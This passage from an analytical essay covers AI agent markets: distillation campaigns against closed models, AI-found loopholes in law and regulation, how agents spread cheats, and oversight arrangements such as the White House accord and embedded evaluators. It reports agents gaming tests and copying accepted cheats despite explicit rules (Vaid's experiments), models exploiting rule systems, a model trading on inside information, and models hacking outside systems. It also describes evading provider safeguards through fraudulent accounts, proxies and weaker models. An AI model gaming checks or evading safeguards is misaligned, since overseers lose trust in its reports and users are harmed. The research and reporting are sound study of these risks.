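A buyer can also copy part of a model's ability without obtaining the model. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the responses of a stronger "teacher". AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and everything else 2%. In the original method, published in 2015, the student learns to match the whole set of probabilities. Its training minimises

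−Σ *T*(*v*) log *S*(*v*)

where *T*(*v*) and *S*(*v*) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token *v*, and the sum runs over all tokens.

Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, because its API (the interface through which programs send it requests) doesn't reveal the necessary probabilities, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. They see only the token *y* that the teacher chose, so they minimise

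−log *S*(*y*)

If the teacher's tokens are sampled from its own probabilities, the second expression equals the first on average. Of 100 answers given to the student, about 90 would be Canberra and about eight would be Sydney. Copiers can therefore partly make up for the hidden probabilities by collecting more answers.

They particularly want reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. These give the student model every step to imitate instead of only the final answer.

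The same thing could happen in an agent market. A rival could buy 20,000 customs translations from the translator's agent at $1 each and train its own model on them. The translator earns $20,000 and the marketplace's log records 20,000 ordinary sales, so the translator may not notice a problem until the rival, who had seemed a good customer, stops buying.

### Campaigns against closed models

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of copying from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The paper attributes over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying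 requests with those of unrelated customers.

A single request revealed little. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which any business might send. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns, and technical data attached to the requests led Anthropic to specific researchers. Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training.

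Other developers reported similar attempts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Google's Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google's systems detected the campaign in real time. Google traced such attempts to companies and researchers around the world. According to Just Security, OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had used disguised third-party routers to get around OpenAI's access restrictions.

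The campaigns reported later were much larger. In June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. In September, Anthropic published new minimum figures, which partly overlap with those from June and are the basis for the daily averages below.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
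|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic made these counts itself, and it has a commercial interest in the subject. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The American government supports the general accusation. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies, including every company in the table except Xiaomi, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

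### What the checks and logs achieved

Anthropic could identify the companies behind the accounts from its records, but it couldn't recover what they had copied. The copying continued after it was exposed in February. DeepSeek's count rose from 150,000 exchanges to 12.1 million in two weeks of July, though some of the increase may reflect better detection.

Limits on individual accounts wouldn't have helped much. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds, a rate a busy coding agent could also reach. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

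These cases are a poor test of universal identity checks, because Anthropic requires proof of identity only when an account shows signs of abuse. Checking everyone would have made it harder to create fake customers, but would have done less to stop proxy services from using access keys they stole from legitimate companies.

A check would have done nothing about transcripts that other people had already collected. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors. The users in those conversations were not trying to copy anything, and many could probably have passed a check.

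Moonshot had an even better disguise. It forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and passed off Claude's answers as its own model's. It kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Because the questions came from people with real work to do, their content would have looked like normal use.

Goodhart's boundary problem also appeared between operators. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but Fable's safeguards hindered the attempt. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. The three American agencies recommend that developers, cloud platforms and resellers compare signs of abuse, since a copier can spread its requests across all of them.

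### Why filtering outputs is difficult

A sandbox operator can hold back a payment without damaging anything else the market produces. But the information an operator would want to hold back may be the product itself. A customer who pays for a research result has to receive it, and can then copy it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose human review of outputs but doubt that people could keep up. In the Alibaba campaign, reviewing a day's 3 million exchanges at one minute each would take 6,250 people working eight hours. The reviewers would probably approve nearly all of them, since each exchange looks harmless on its own.

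Filtering by subject has a different weakness. Anthropic found in its own research that distilling a frontier model can help the copier achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the copied exchanges barely cover those subjects. The copy gains general reasoning that applies across fields, without the original model's safeguards. An operator could therefore block every question about viruses and still export some of the ability to answer them.

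Developers have therefore tried to make outputs less useful to copiers. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing all of it, which also makes the work harder for honest customers to check. An operator that kept full reasoning traces in its decision logs would be storing what copiers most want.

The three agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. Suppose 100 of a market's 10,000 buyers are copiers, and a detector flags 90% of them along with 2% of honest buyers. It would flag 90 copiers and 198 honest buyers, so most of the altered answers would go to honest buyers. A company that received a slightly wrong customs form might not find out until its goods reached the border. Openly blocking suspected copiers would at least let the honest buyers among them complain.

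Limits on data volume protect large files better than small ones. At 10 kilobytes per reply, copying out a 744-gigabyte model would take about 74 million replies, while a 20-kilobyte skill file would take two.

Operators can do more to keep methods inside the sandbox when customers want only a result. The furniture maker needs its sofa in Oslo, so the sandbox could release a booking number and keep the haulier's planning software inside. Tomašev and colleagues would also divide the market itself, making a slow, monitored gateway the only route between an agent that runs code and one that handles data. A copier who got into one part then could not copy everything. Neither measure helps much when the customer is buying research, because the customer is paying for the explanation.

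### Laws that govern knowledge

Governments and banks were trying to control the movement of knowledge long before AI agents existed. American export controls cover technical data and software as well as goods. Explaining a controlled technology to a foreign engineer can count as an export even if both people are in California. This is why the government's June letter about Fable and Mythos also restricted Anthropic's foreign staff.

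The history of encryption shows how such controls can fail. In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. At the time, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years but closed the case in 1996 without charging him. The export rules did not restrict printed books, so supporters published the program's code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned a later version back into a computer.

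The controls did affect large companies. For much of the 1990s, Netscape and Microsoft gave most foreign customers browsers with deliberately weak encryption. Export law held back firms that had something to lose but did not stop the copying, and similar rules for agents' skills might have the same effect.

In the United States, trade secret law lets the owner of valuable information sue after someone has obtained it by theft or deception, provided the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. Reverse engineering a product bought honestly is legal. A company that used false identities to get access to a model would therefore be in a weaker position than the translator's customer, who bought 20,000 translations openly.

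A contract can forbid that customer to train a rival model, but the ban works only if someone enforces it. AI developers have long prohibited such use in their terms, yet Interconnects notes that they had taken no action against smaller model builders. Congress is considering stronger measures, and Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urges it to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. She also wants the government to put the Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the firms it names. These penalties might deter another distillation campaign, but they could not remove what a student model has already learned.

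Banks use information barriers to keep employees who know about a coming takeover away from those who trade shares. The two groups have separate offices and computer access, and the bank keeps lists of shares that staff may not trade. Someone who gets past the barrier must usually trade to profit, so compliance staff can compare trades with later news. A sandbox operator could look for misuse of a leaked price forecast in the same way. But a rival that has copied a packing procedure can use it in its own warehouse without making a trade that the operator could examine.

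### What a copy is worth

Unlike money, which is worth the same to anyone who steals it, a copied result may be worth little to the copier. If its value halves every three months, a result worth $1 million today will be worth $62,500 in a year. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign to copy Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, apparently because what it copied from older models was losing value.

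Training a model on copied answers also leaves a lot of work to do. Interconnects estimates that the exchanges in the February disclosure contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, a substantial amount given that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, used about 20 billion for the comparable stage of training. But copiers have to do the next stage, reinforcement learning, themselves. In that stage, a model improves by attempting tasks and getting scores for its attempts, and generating those attempts takes most of the computing power. Training on answers from a stronger model also sometimes makes the copier's model worse.

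Nathan Lambert's later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that distillation is becoming less important as this later training grows. Copied answers are most useful when a developer enters an unfamiliar field. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise calls them a helpful start but far from the main source of Chinese progress. Copiers may also struggle to make the next advance, since many of the most notable innovations have come from the companies with the most computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

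The three American agencies disagree and call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development. They infer this largely from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it improved their models. The agencies also say Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable came out too late to have affected K3.

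SCSP, an American think tank, cautions that test scores can't separate the effect of copying from that of Chinese companies' own engineering. In its figures for one index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by November. According to ASIS International, a White House memo on distillation said only that copied products can appear comparable on selected tests.

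Smaller copies need other resources too. A skill file is useless without a model good enough to follow it, although open-weight models make such a model easier to find. An agent earns nothing from a copied procedure for hospital billing unless a hospital trusts the agent with its records.

All this protects the original owner's profits better than it protects the public. A forecast may be worthless within a week, but a method for making a dangerous pathogen could remain harmful for decades, and someone who copied it would not need customers or a reputation to use it. They would still need a laboratory and materials, which can't be copied the way information can, and controls on those would still work after the method left the sandbox.

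## Will agents find gaps in the rules faster than anyone can close them?

Agents could teach one another ways around a rule. The damage this does depends partly on the response lag, which is the time from the first use of a gap in the rules to its effective closure. In finance, this lag can last for years.

### Rule, avoidance, new rule

The economist Edward Kane described financial regulation as a repeated game, which he called the regulatory dialectic. A government imposes a rule, firms find a way around it, the government writes a new rule, and firms look for a way around that one too. Firms usually move faster because whoever finds a gap keeps the profit, while an official who closes one gains little and has to satisfy people with conflicting interests.

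According to Kane's *Regulatory Policy for a Changing Financial Services Industry*, a chapter from the 1980s, a rule holds only if getting around it costs a firm more than the extra profit the firm would make. By then, technology had been lowering that cost for 20 years, so a rule that once worked could fail without anyone changing it. Many firms could get around a rule just by reorganising slightly or relabelling a product.

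Regulation Q, which capped the interest American banks could pay on deposits, failed in this way. The first money market fund opened in 1971 and paid savers market rates. The cap did not apply because savers held shares in the fund, not deposits. These funds stayed small until market rates rose far above the cap, then grew from about $4 billion at the end of 1977 to about $186 billion at the end of 1981, doubling roughly every nine months. In October 1982 Congress let banks offer a competing account without a cap, and banks began selling it that December.

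Congress took about 11 years to close the gap, and did so by lifting the rule for these accounts. The funds' assets fell by nearly a fifth in 1983.

Kane's chapter explains part of the delay. In the early 1970s, regulators lifted the cap on large certificates of deposit to help big banks compete. Money market funds could then collect money from small savers and lend it to those banks, which drew deposits away from smaller banks. Bank regulators might have liked to restrict the funds, but the SEC, which supervised the funds, opposed their attempts to gain that power.

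Kane did not think every gap was harmful. Small savers had been earning little more than 5% while prices rose by over 10% a year, and the funds gave them a better return. Heavy use of a gap in a sandbox might likewise show that a rule was blocking useful trade. But learning from gaps this way takes time, and the harm from mistakes has to be tolerable.

In *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short* (2020), the law professors Dan Awrey and Kathryn Judge blame the rulemaking process, which they argue rests on the assumption that regulators can learn what they need to know in advance and that the facts will then stay the same. An American agency normally has to publish a draft, invite comments, respond to them and justify the costs, and opponents can still sue. By the time the rule takes effect, the product it describes may have changed. The agencies that missed the GENIUS Act's deadline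 for stablecoin rules did so even though Congress had given them a year and clear instructions about what the rules should cover.

### Supervisors at human speed

The economists Danielsson and Uthemann think financial authorities are already losing an arms race with the private sector (*Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, 2024). They argue in a 2025 briefing for the Systemic Risk Centre that AI is very good at searching for regulatory arbitrage, such as trades that produce the same economic result with a lower capital charge. They also doubt that the Basel III liquidity rule, which requires banks to hold enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals, will work as well once AI manages banks' cash. For example, a program might schedule large repayments for day 31.

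Supervisors still rely on periodic reports and inspections, and on penalties such as fines and lost bonuses. These penalties may restrain a banker but do not deter an algorithm. Supervisors also have to look for gaps across the whole rulebook, because a single gap is enough for someone trying to get around it.

Danielsson and Uthemann want supervisors to build AI into their core work and link it directly to the AI systems of the firms they supervise. A supervisor could then ask a bank's system how it would respond to a proposed rule. If the answer involved day 31, the supervisor could rewrite the draft before it took effect. Authorities that can't share confidential data could each train a model separately and share only the weights. The economists expect most authorities to struggle to pay for this, since a good private AI system can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

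The remedy would do more to speed up finding gaps than closing them. If the liquidity rule were already in force, a supervisor who discovered the day-31 trick on Monday would still have to start the procedure that Awrey and Judge describe. A bank might also connect a more cautious system than the one it trades with. The briefing contains no measurement of how quickly AI finds arbitrage. In the one experiment it cites, a model traded on inside information, which is breaking a rule, not finding a way around it.

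### What models have found so far

Tax law provides a more direct test. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested two models from 2024 on 36 known American strategies for reducing tax. For each strategy, the models received the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and had to invent the steps. An expert judged 18 of the 72 resulting strategies fully workable, and one of those was apparently new.

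The new strategy uses a fund that makes two opposite bets. Suppose a taxpayer owns 80% of the fund, and one bet loses $100,000 while the other gains $100,000. The fund sells the losing bet first, so the taxpayer reports a loss of $80,000. Other investors then add money, which cuts the taxpayer's share to 20%. When the fund sells the winning bet later that year, the taxpayer reports a gain of $20,000. The taxpayer has a net deduction of $60,000, even though the fund broke even on the two bets.

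The models were much worse at recognising failure. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 known strategies so that the strategy could not work, and three newer models still called between 12 and 20 of the altered strategies viable. So an expert, who might charge over $1,000 an hour, had to check the models' ideas. In an agent market, checking could be almost free, because an agent can attempt a small trade and see whether the software accepts it.

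*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) tested models on flaws that lawyers had planted in real legislation. The best of six models from mid-2025 found 10%, with a wide margin of error. The paper focuses on flaws that disrupt government immediately and take weeks or months to repair. In 2017, for example, Australian politicians realised that a constitutional ban on dual citizens in parliament, in force since 1901, disqualified several of them, which led to a crisis that lasted about 18 months. The flaw had done little harm for over a century because hardly anybody had looked for it. If AI makes such flaws easy to find, many old rules could lose that protection.

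More recent models have found real flaws. Ringe and Folkerts (2026), in *Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, used language models to look for German regulations that failed to cite the law authorising them, which makes the unauthorised parts void. They found one such flaw in a confidentiality rule on occupational diseases and published the flaw less than three months after the rule took effect on 1 August 2026. They say they found a substantial number of flaws but give no error rate, and a court might disagree with them. Schneier (2026), a security expert, thinks in *AIs Hacking the Law* that this kind of search is at an early stage but definitely coming.

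In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems, including 32 based on real regulations with later amendments removed. A model proposed plans, a simulator scored the results, and training made high-scoring plans more likely. After each round, the researchers turned every successful exploit into a new rule against it. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but it rediscovered those behind 61% of the real amendments.

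In one simulation, the model earned points for getting a traveller to a destination cheaply. It proposed buying a ticket to somewhere further away, with a connection at the traveller's destination, and skipping the last flight. The plan had the traveller carry only hand luggage, because checked bags go to the final stop, and leave out the frequent-flyer number. It exploited weaknesses that nine of ten real airline countermeasures were meant to close.

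These loopholes were already public, so the model may have read about them. Without further training, it found 54% of them by generating a large batch of plans at once. The 61% is therefore better evidence that models can exploit known loopholes than that they can find new ones.

The results on repairs are more relevant to the response lag. When Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five of the simulations, new loopholes kept appearing. Many fixes blocked the wording of a plan but left its mechanism intact. Making the penalties 20 times larger delayed the model's discovery of the first loophole but hardly reduced the share of loopholes it eventually found.

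Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing assistants and found that stating a penalty can backfire by making a legal duty a calculation that favours breaking it. Someone who uses a real gap may face no penalty. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents*, worries about exploits that are immune from legal action. Closing such a gap would prevent further use, but those who had already used it might keep their gains.

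### How a gap spreads

A gap that one agent finds does little harm if no other agent uses it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how cheating spreads. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions prohibited code written to fool the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

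Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a record showing their teammates' code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat didn't always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. An operator that closes a gap should therefore also remove the trick from any record that agents can read, because agents may otherwise adapt it or try it on another marketplace.

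Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, doubling about every two rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Warnings worked much less well after the system had accepted a cheat. In a team experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the record showed no verdict.

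Agents could keep cheating after moving to a new task. In one conversation, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem after seeing an earlier cheat accepted, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. The figure was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Restarting agents after closing a gap might therefore reduce further cheating.

The results may not carry over to trade. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results also depended heavily on the model. Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model that readily copied cheats, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. On the other hand, the agents that cheated were breaking an explicit rule, and agents would probably be more willing to exploit a gap that no rule forbids.

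### Counting the doublings

Suppose the use of a gap doubles every *d* days and closing it takes *L* days. By the time it closes, use has grown by a factor of

2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>

| Use doubles every | The gap stays open for | Growth in use |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 3 years | 8 times |
| Week | 2 days | 1.2 times |
| Week | 4 weeks | 16 times |

An operator that closes a gap in four weeks acts about 39 times faster than a legislature that takes three years. But if use of the gap doubles every week in the operator's case and every year in the legislature's, it grows 16-fold before the operator closes the gap and only 8-fold before the legislature does. Whether a response is fast enough therefore depends on how many times use doubles before the gap is closed.

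The lag also includes the time before anyone notices the gap. If the operator takes 26 days to spot it and an engineer takes two more to write a fix, the growth over the full 28 days is 16 times, compared with 1.2 times over the two days of programming alone. Anthropic took from January to August to find one of the intrusions in its own test records. Better monitoring might therefore shorten the lag more than faster programming would.

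If nobody closes the gap, its use grows until every eligible trade uses it. Suppose one trade in 1,000 uses it at first. Use would reach nearly all of them after ten doublings, which take ten years if use doubles yearly and ten weeks if it doubles weekly. If a legislature took three years to respond, only 0.8% of trades would be using the gap by then under yearly doubling, but under weekly doubling nearly all of them would have been using it for more than two and a half years.

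Real growth is less regular than this. Money market funds barely grew for several years and then took off when interest rates rose. Someone who finds a profitable gap may also keep it secret, as tax advisers often do. Use of the gap then grows slowly, but the operator has fewer chances to notice it.

The number of gaps matters as well. If each fix opens a new gap with probability *p*, closing *N* gaps takes an average of

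*N* ÷ (1 − *p*)

fixes. For 100 gaps, that is 200 fixes if half of them open a new one, and 1,000 if 90% do. An operator that blocks only the wording of each trick, as many of the fixes in Liu and colleagues' simulations did, could stay busy indefinitely while its rulebook became longer and harder for honest users to follow.

### Searching before release

The best argument that agents will be easier to police than banks is that an operator can change its software in hours, while a legislature may need years to change a law. Sadler and Sherburn make the same contrast. I have found no measurements of how long marketplace operators take to close such gaps, so the two-day fix above is an assumption.

 

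An operator can also look for gaps before anyone uses them. The legal scholar Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, compares this to Microsoft's use of a program that checked device drivers for faults before release. Liu and colleagues suggest training a model against a draft rule to find gaps, with experts checking the results. Real legislation is hard to test automatically. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a simulation that exposed a tax loophole, but models were not good enough at translating the law into formal rules. Much of an agent market's rulebook would already be code, so the operator, or anyone else who can read the code, could test that part without translating it.

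Suppose a new rulebook has 100 gaps, and the operator searches for them, finds 61 and closes those. If outsiders use the same model in the same way, they will find only gaps that are already closed. If their search is equally good but independent, they will find about 24 of the remaining 39. The operator's advantage lasts until outsiders get a better model or try a different method, so the operator should repeat the search whenever a stronger model appears.

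Changing rules quickly also has risks. A change made overnight could break contracts between honest agents, and an operator could use sudden changes to favour its own business. Governments follow slow procedures partly to give people a say. An operator could compromise by suspending one type of trade for a few days while it consults users about a permanent rule.

Ringe and Folkerts note that courts also deal with most exploits by interpreting the rules, since a judge can consider what a rule was for. Software lacks this defence, because a program carries out any trade that meets its conditions. An operator could prohibit trades whose only purpose is to get around a limit, but somebody would have to recognise them. When Liu and colleagues asked their model to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% as exploitative.

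### Fixes that need other people

An operator can respond within hours only if the gap is in its own software and the operator is willing to lose the business that depends on the gap.

| Gap | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| An agent splits a payment to stay under a marketplace's limit | The marketplace's operator |
| A tracing number disappears when a task passes from one protocol to another | The protocols' maintainers, then every operator that uses them |
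| A banned owner opens an account on another marketplace | Both operators, by agreeing to share their bans |
| A stablecoin passes between people whom the issuer has no duty to identify | Regulators or legislators |

American exchanges were testing automatic trading halts within weeks of the flash crash, but they took more than 14 years to build the shared audit trail required of them. If use of a gap in the rules doubled every week, it would spread to nearly every eligible trade in about ten weeks, so rival agent operators would need to agree in advance on who can order a temporary stop.

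Governments can sometimes act first and consult later, as the US Commerce Department did in November with its interim rule on AI chips. An agency can do this only where the law already gives it authority over the activity. If AI agents find a gap in that authority, it can't be closed until the legislature acts.

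## Will private operators enforce a boundary that costs them business?

The operator of an agent marketplace can suspend an agent in seconds without going to court. A public regulator has legal force, but it usually has to gather evidence, give notice and defend its decision on appeal. It also gets much of its information from the companies it supervises. Unlike a regulator, however, an operator loses a fee and perhaps a customer when it stops a trade.

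### What strictness costs an operator

Suppose an agent pays a marketplace $10,000 a year in fees and has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million in damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $100,000 a year. If the operator would bear 5% of it, through lawsuits and lost customers, it would lose $5,000 a year on average and keep the other $5,000 in fees. The operator gains by suspending the agent only if it would bear more than 10% of the damage.

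Reputation gives operators a strong reason to fight fraud against their own customers, because buyers leave a marketplace where agents cheat them. It gives them less reason to stop agents from harming outsiders, since customers may never hear about it. Fear of regulation can also make companies stricter, but if one company's restraint persuades Congress not to pass a law, its careless competitors benefit just as much.

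Competition makes strict exit controls more expensive. Imagine two marketplaces, A and B, that could each earn $100 million a year. The controls cost $10 million to run, and a strict marketplace loses $20 million of business to a lax rival. Crashes cost each marketplace an average of $15 million a year if one of the two is lax, and $30 million if both are.

| A's yearly profit | B is strict | B is lax |
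|---|---|---|
| A is strict | $90 million | $55 million |
| A is lax | $105 million | $70 million |

A earns $15 million more by being lax, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both are lax and end up with $70 million each, although they would each have $90 million if both were strict. The numbers are invented to illustrate the collective action problem that Tomašev and colleagues see in permeability.

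The two could agree to be strict, but competitors who agree on terms of trade may break antitrust law. People in the United States are debating whether AI companies need an antitrust waiver to work together on safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they already have more room to do so than this debate suggests. An agreement would also need a penalty for breaking it. In the example, an expected penalty of more than $15 million would make strictness the better choice whatever the rival did.

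AI companies have sometimes put speed ahead of safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That decision concerned model testing, so it is only indirect evidence of how an operator would treat a paying customer's agent. Game companies faced a conflict more like the operator's, because the gold farmers they were supposed to ban often paid for subscriptions.

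### Stockbrokers and card networks

Finance has long relied on private enforcers. Stock exchanges wrote rules for their members and could expel those who broke them. Today almost every American broker that deals with the public must by law belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that brokers fund and that can fine or expel them. An expelled broker can't join a more lenient body instead. The SEC oversees FINRA and approves its rules.

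FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), owned the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers who traded on it. In the early 1990s, share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, and dealers profited from the gap between the prices at which they bought and sold. Christie and Schultz examined 100 actively traded shares in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994). For 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths, so the gap was at least a quarter of a dollar. An investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares paid the dealers at least $250, compared with $125 for a gap of an eighth.

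Newspapers reported the findings in May 1994. Almost immediately, dealers in several of the largest shares began to use odd eighths, and the gap between buying and selling prices in those shares fell by nearly half. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police its dealers, who had too much influence over it. The NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. It had always had the information, since the quotes appeared on its own market's screens, but two outside academics found the pattern because they had no reason to overlook it.

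Card networks had more success against people who sold counterfeit goods through spam email. Visa and Mastercard mostly deal with merchants through the merchants' banks, and they can fine a bank that serves merchants who break the rules. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam and found that three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in their study.

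In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy and colleagues studied what happened when brand owners made test purchases from sellers of counterfeits and complained to the card networks. Banks closed the sellers' accounts, and many sellers, especially of counterfeit software, struggled to replace them. Others moved to new banks or screened their customers to keep out test buyers, so the brand owners had to keep up the pressure.

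The brand owners kept looking for violations because they were losing money, while Nasdaq's investors each lost a little without noticing. The card networks also penalized the banks that earned fees from the sellers. A sandbox could do the same by letting injured outsiders make test trades and fining the operator that hosted the offending agent. This would work better against fraud, which has identifiable victims, than against a slow build-up of risk that has not yet hurt anyone.

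### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to keep the models from hacking outside systems. They also agreed to outside evaluation and to reviews by an independent board committee. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it. The one-page text refers only vaguely to possible future laws or regulations.

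In December the companies agreed to dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

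The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company that hires one by December 31 could meet its own deadline before the auditor has examined anything.

The chemical industry's experience suggests that a voluntary code may not work without penalties. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a code called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members improved their environmental record more slowly than non-members. Weak performers may have joined to protect their reputation. The AI accord has fewer members and gets far more public attention, so a signatory that ignored it would be easier to notice.

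The accord covers models but not markets, so it sets no rules for payments between agents, exit points or the identity of owners. It would remove one way out of a sandbox if it kept models from hacking outside systems. Amazon and Microsoft, which host a large share of the world's AI, are not among the six signatories.

### What outside evaluators may publish

The accord's promise of outside evaluation has already led to some unusual arrangements. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026),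 it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

Anthropic says it can't publish all safety-relevant information, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to examine that information and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks. The evaluator METR had worked on several reviews of the company's Risk Reports over the previous year. Readers of such a review have to trust METR about whatever the published version leaves out.

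OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on OpenAI's own alignment tests.

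Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo's reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no record of it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined, but it couldn't publish what the engineer said.

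The evaluators may not hear such things often. They can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has pre-approved, and none of them can read the company's internal chat, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. In December, Apollo's head of research said OpenAI was treating the task as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

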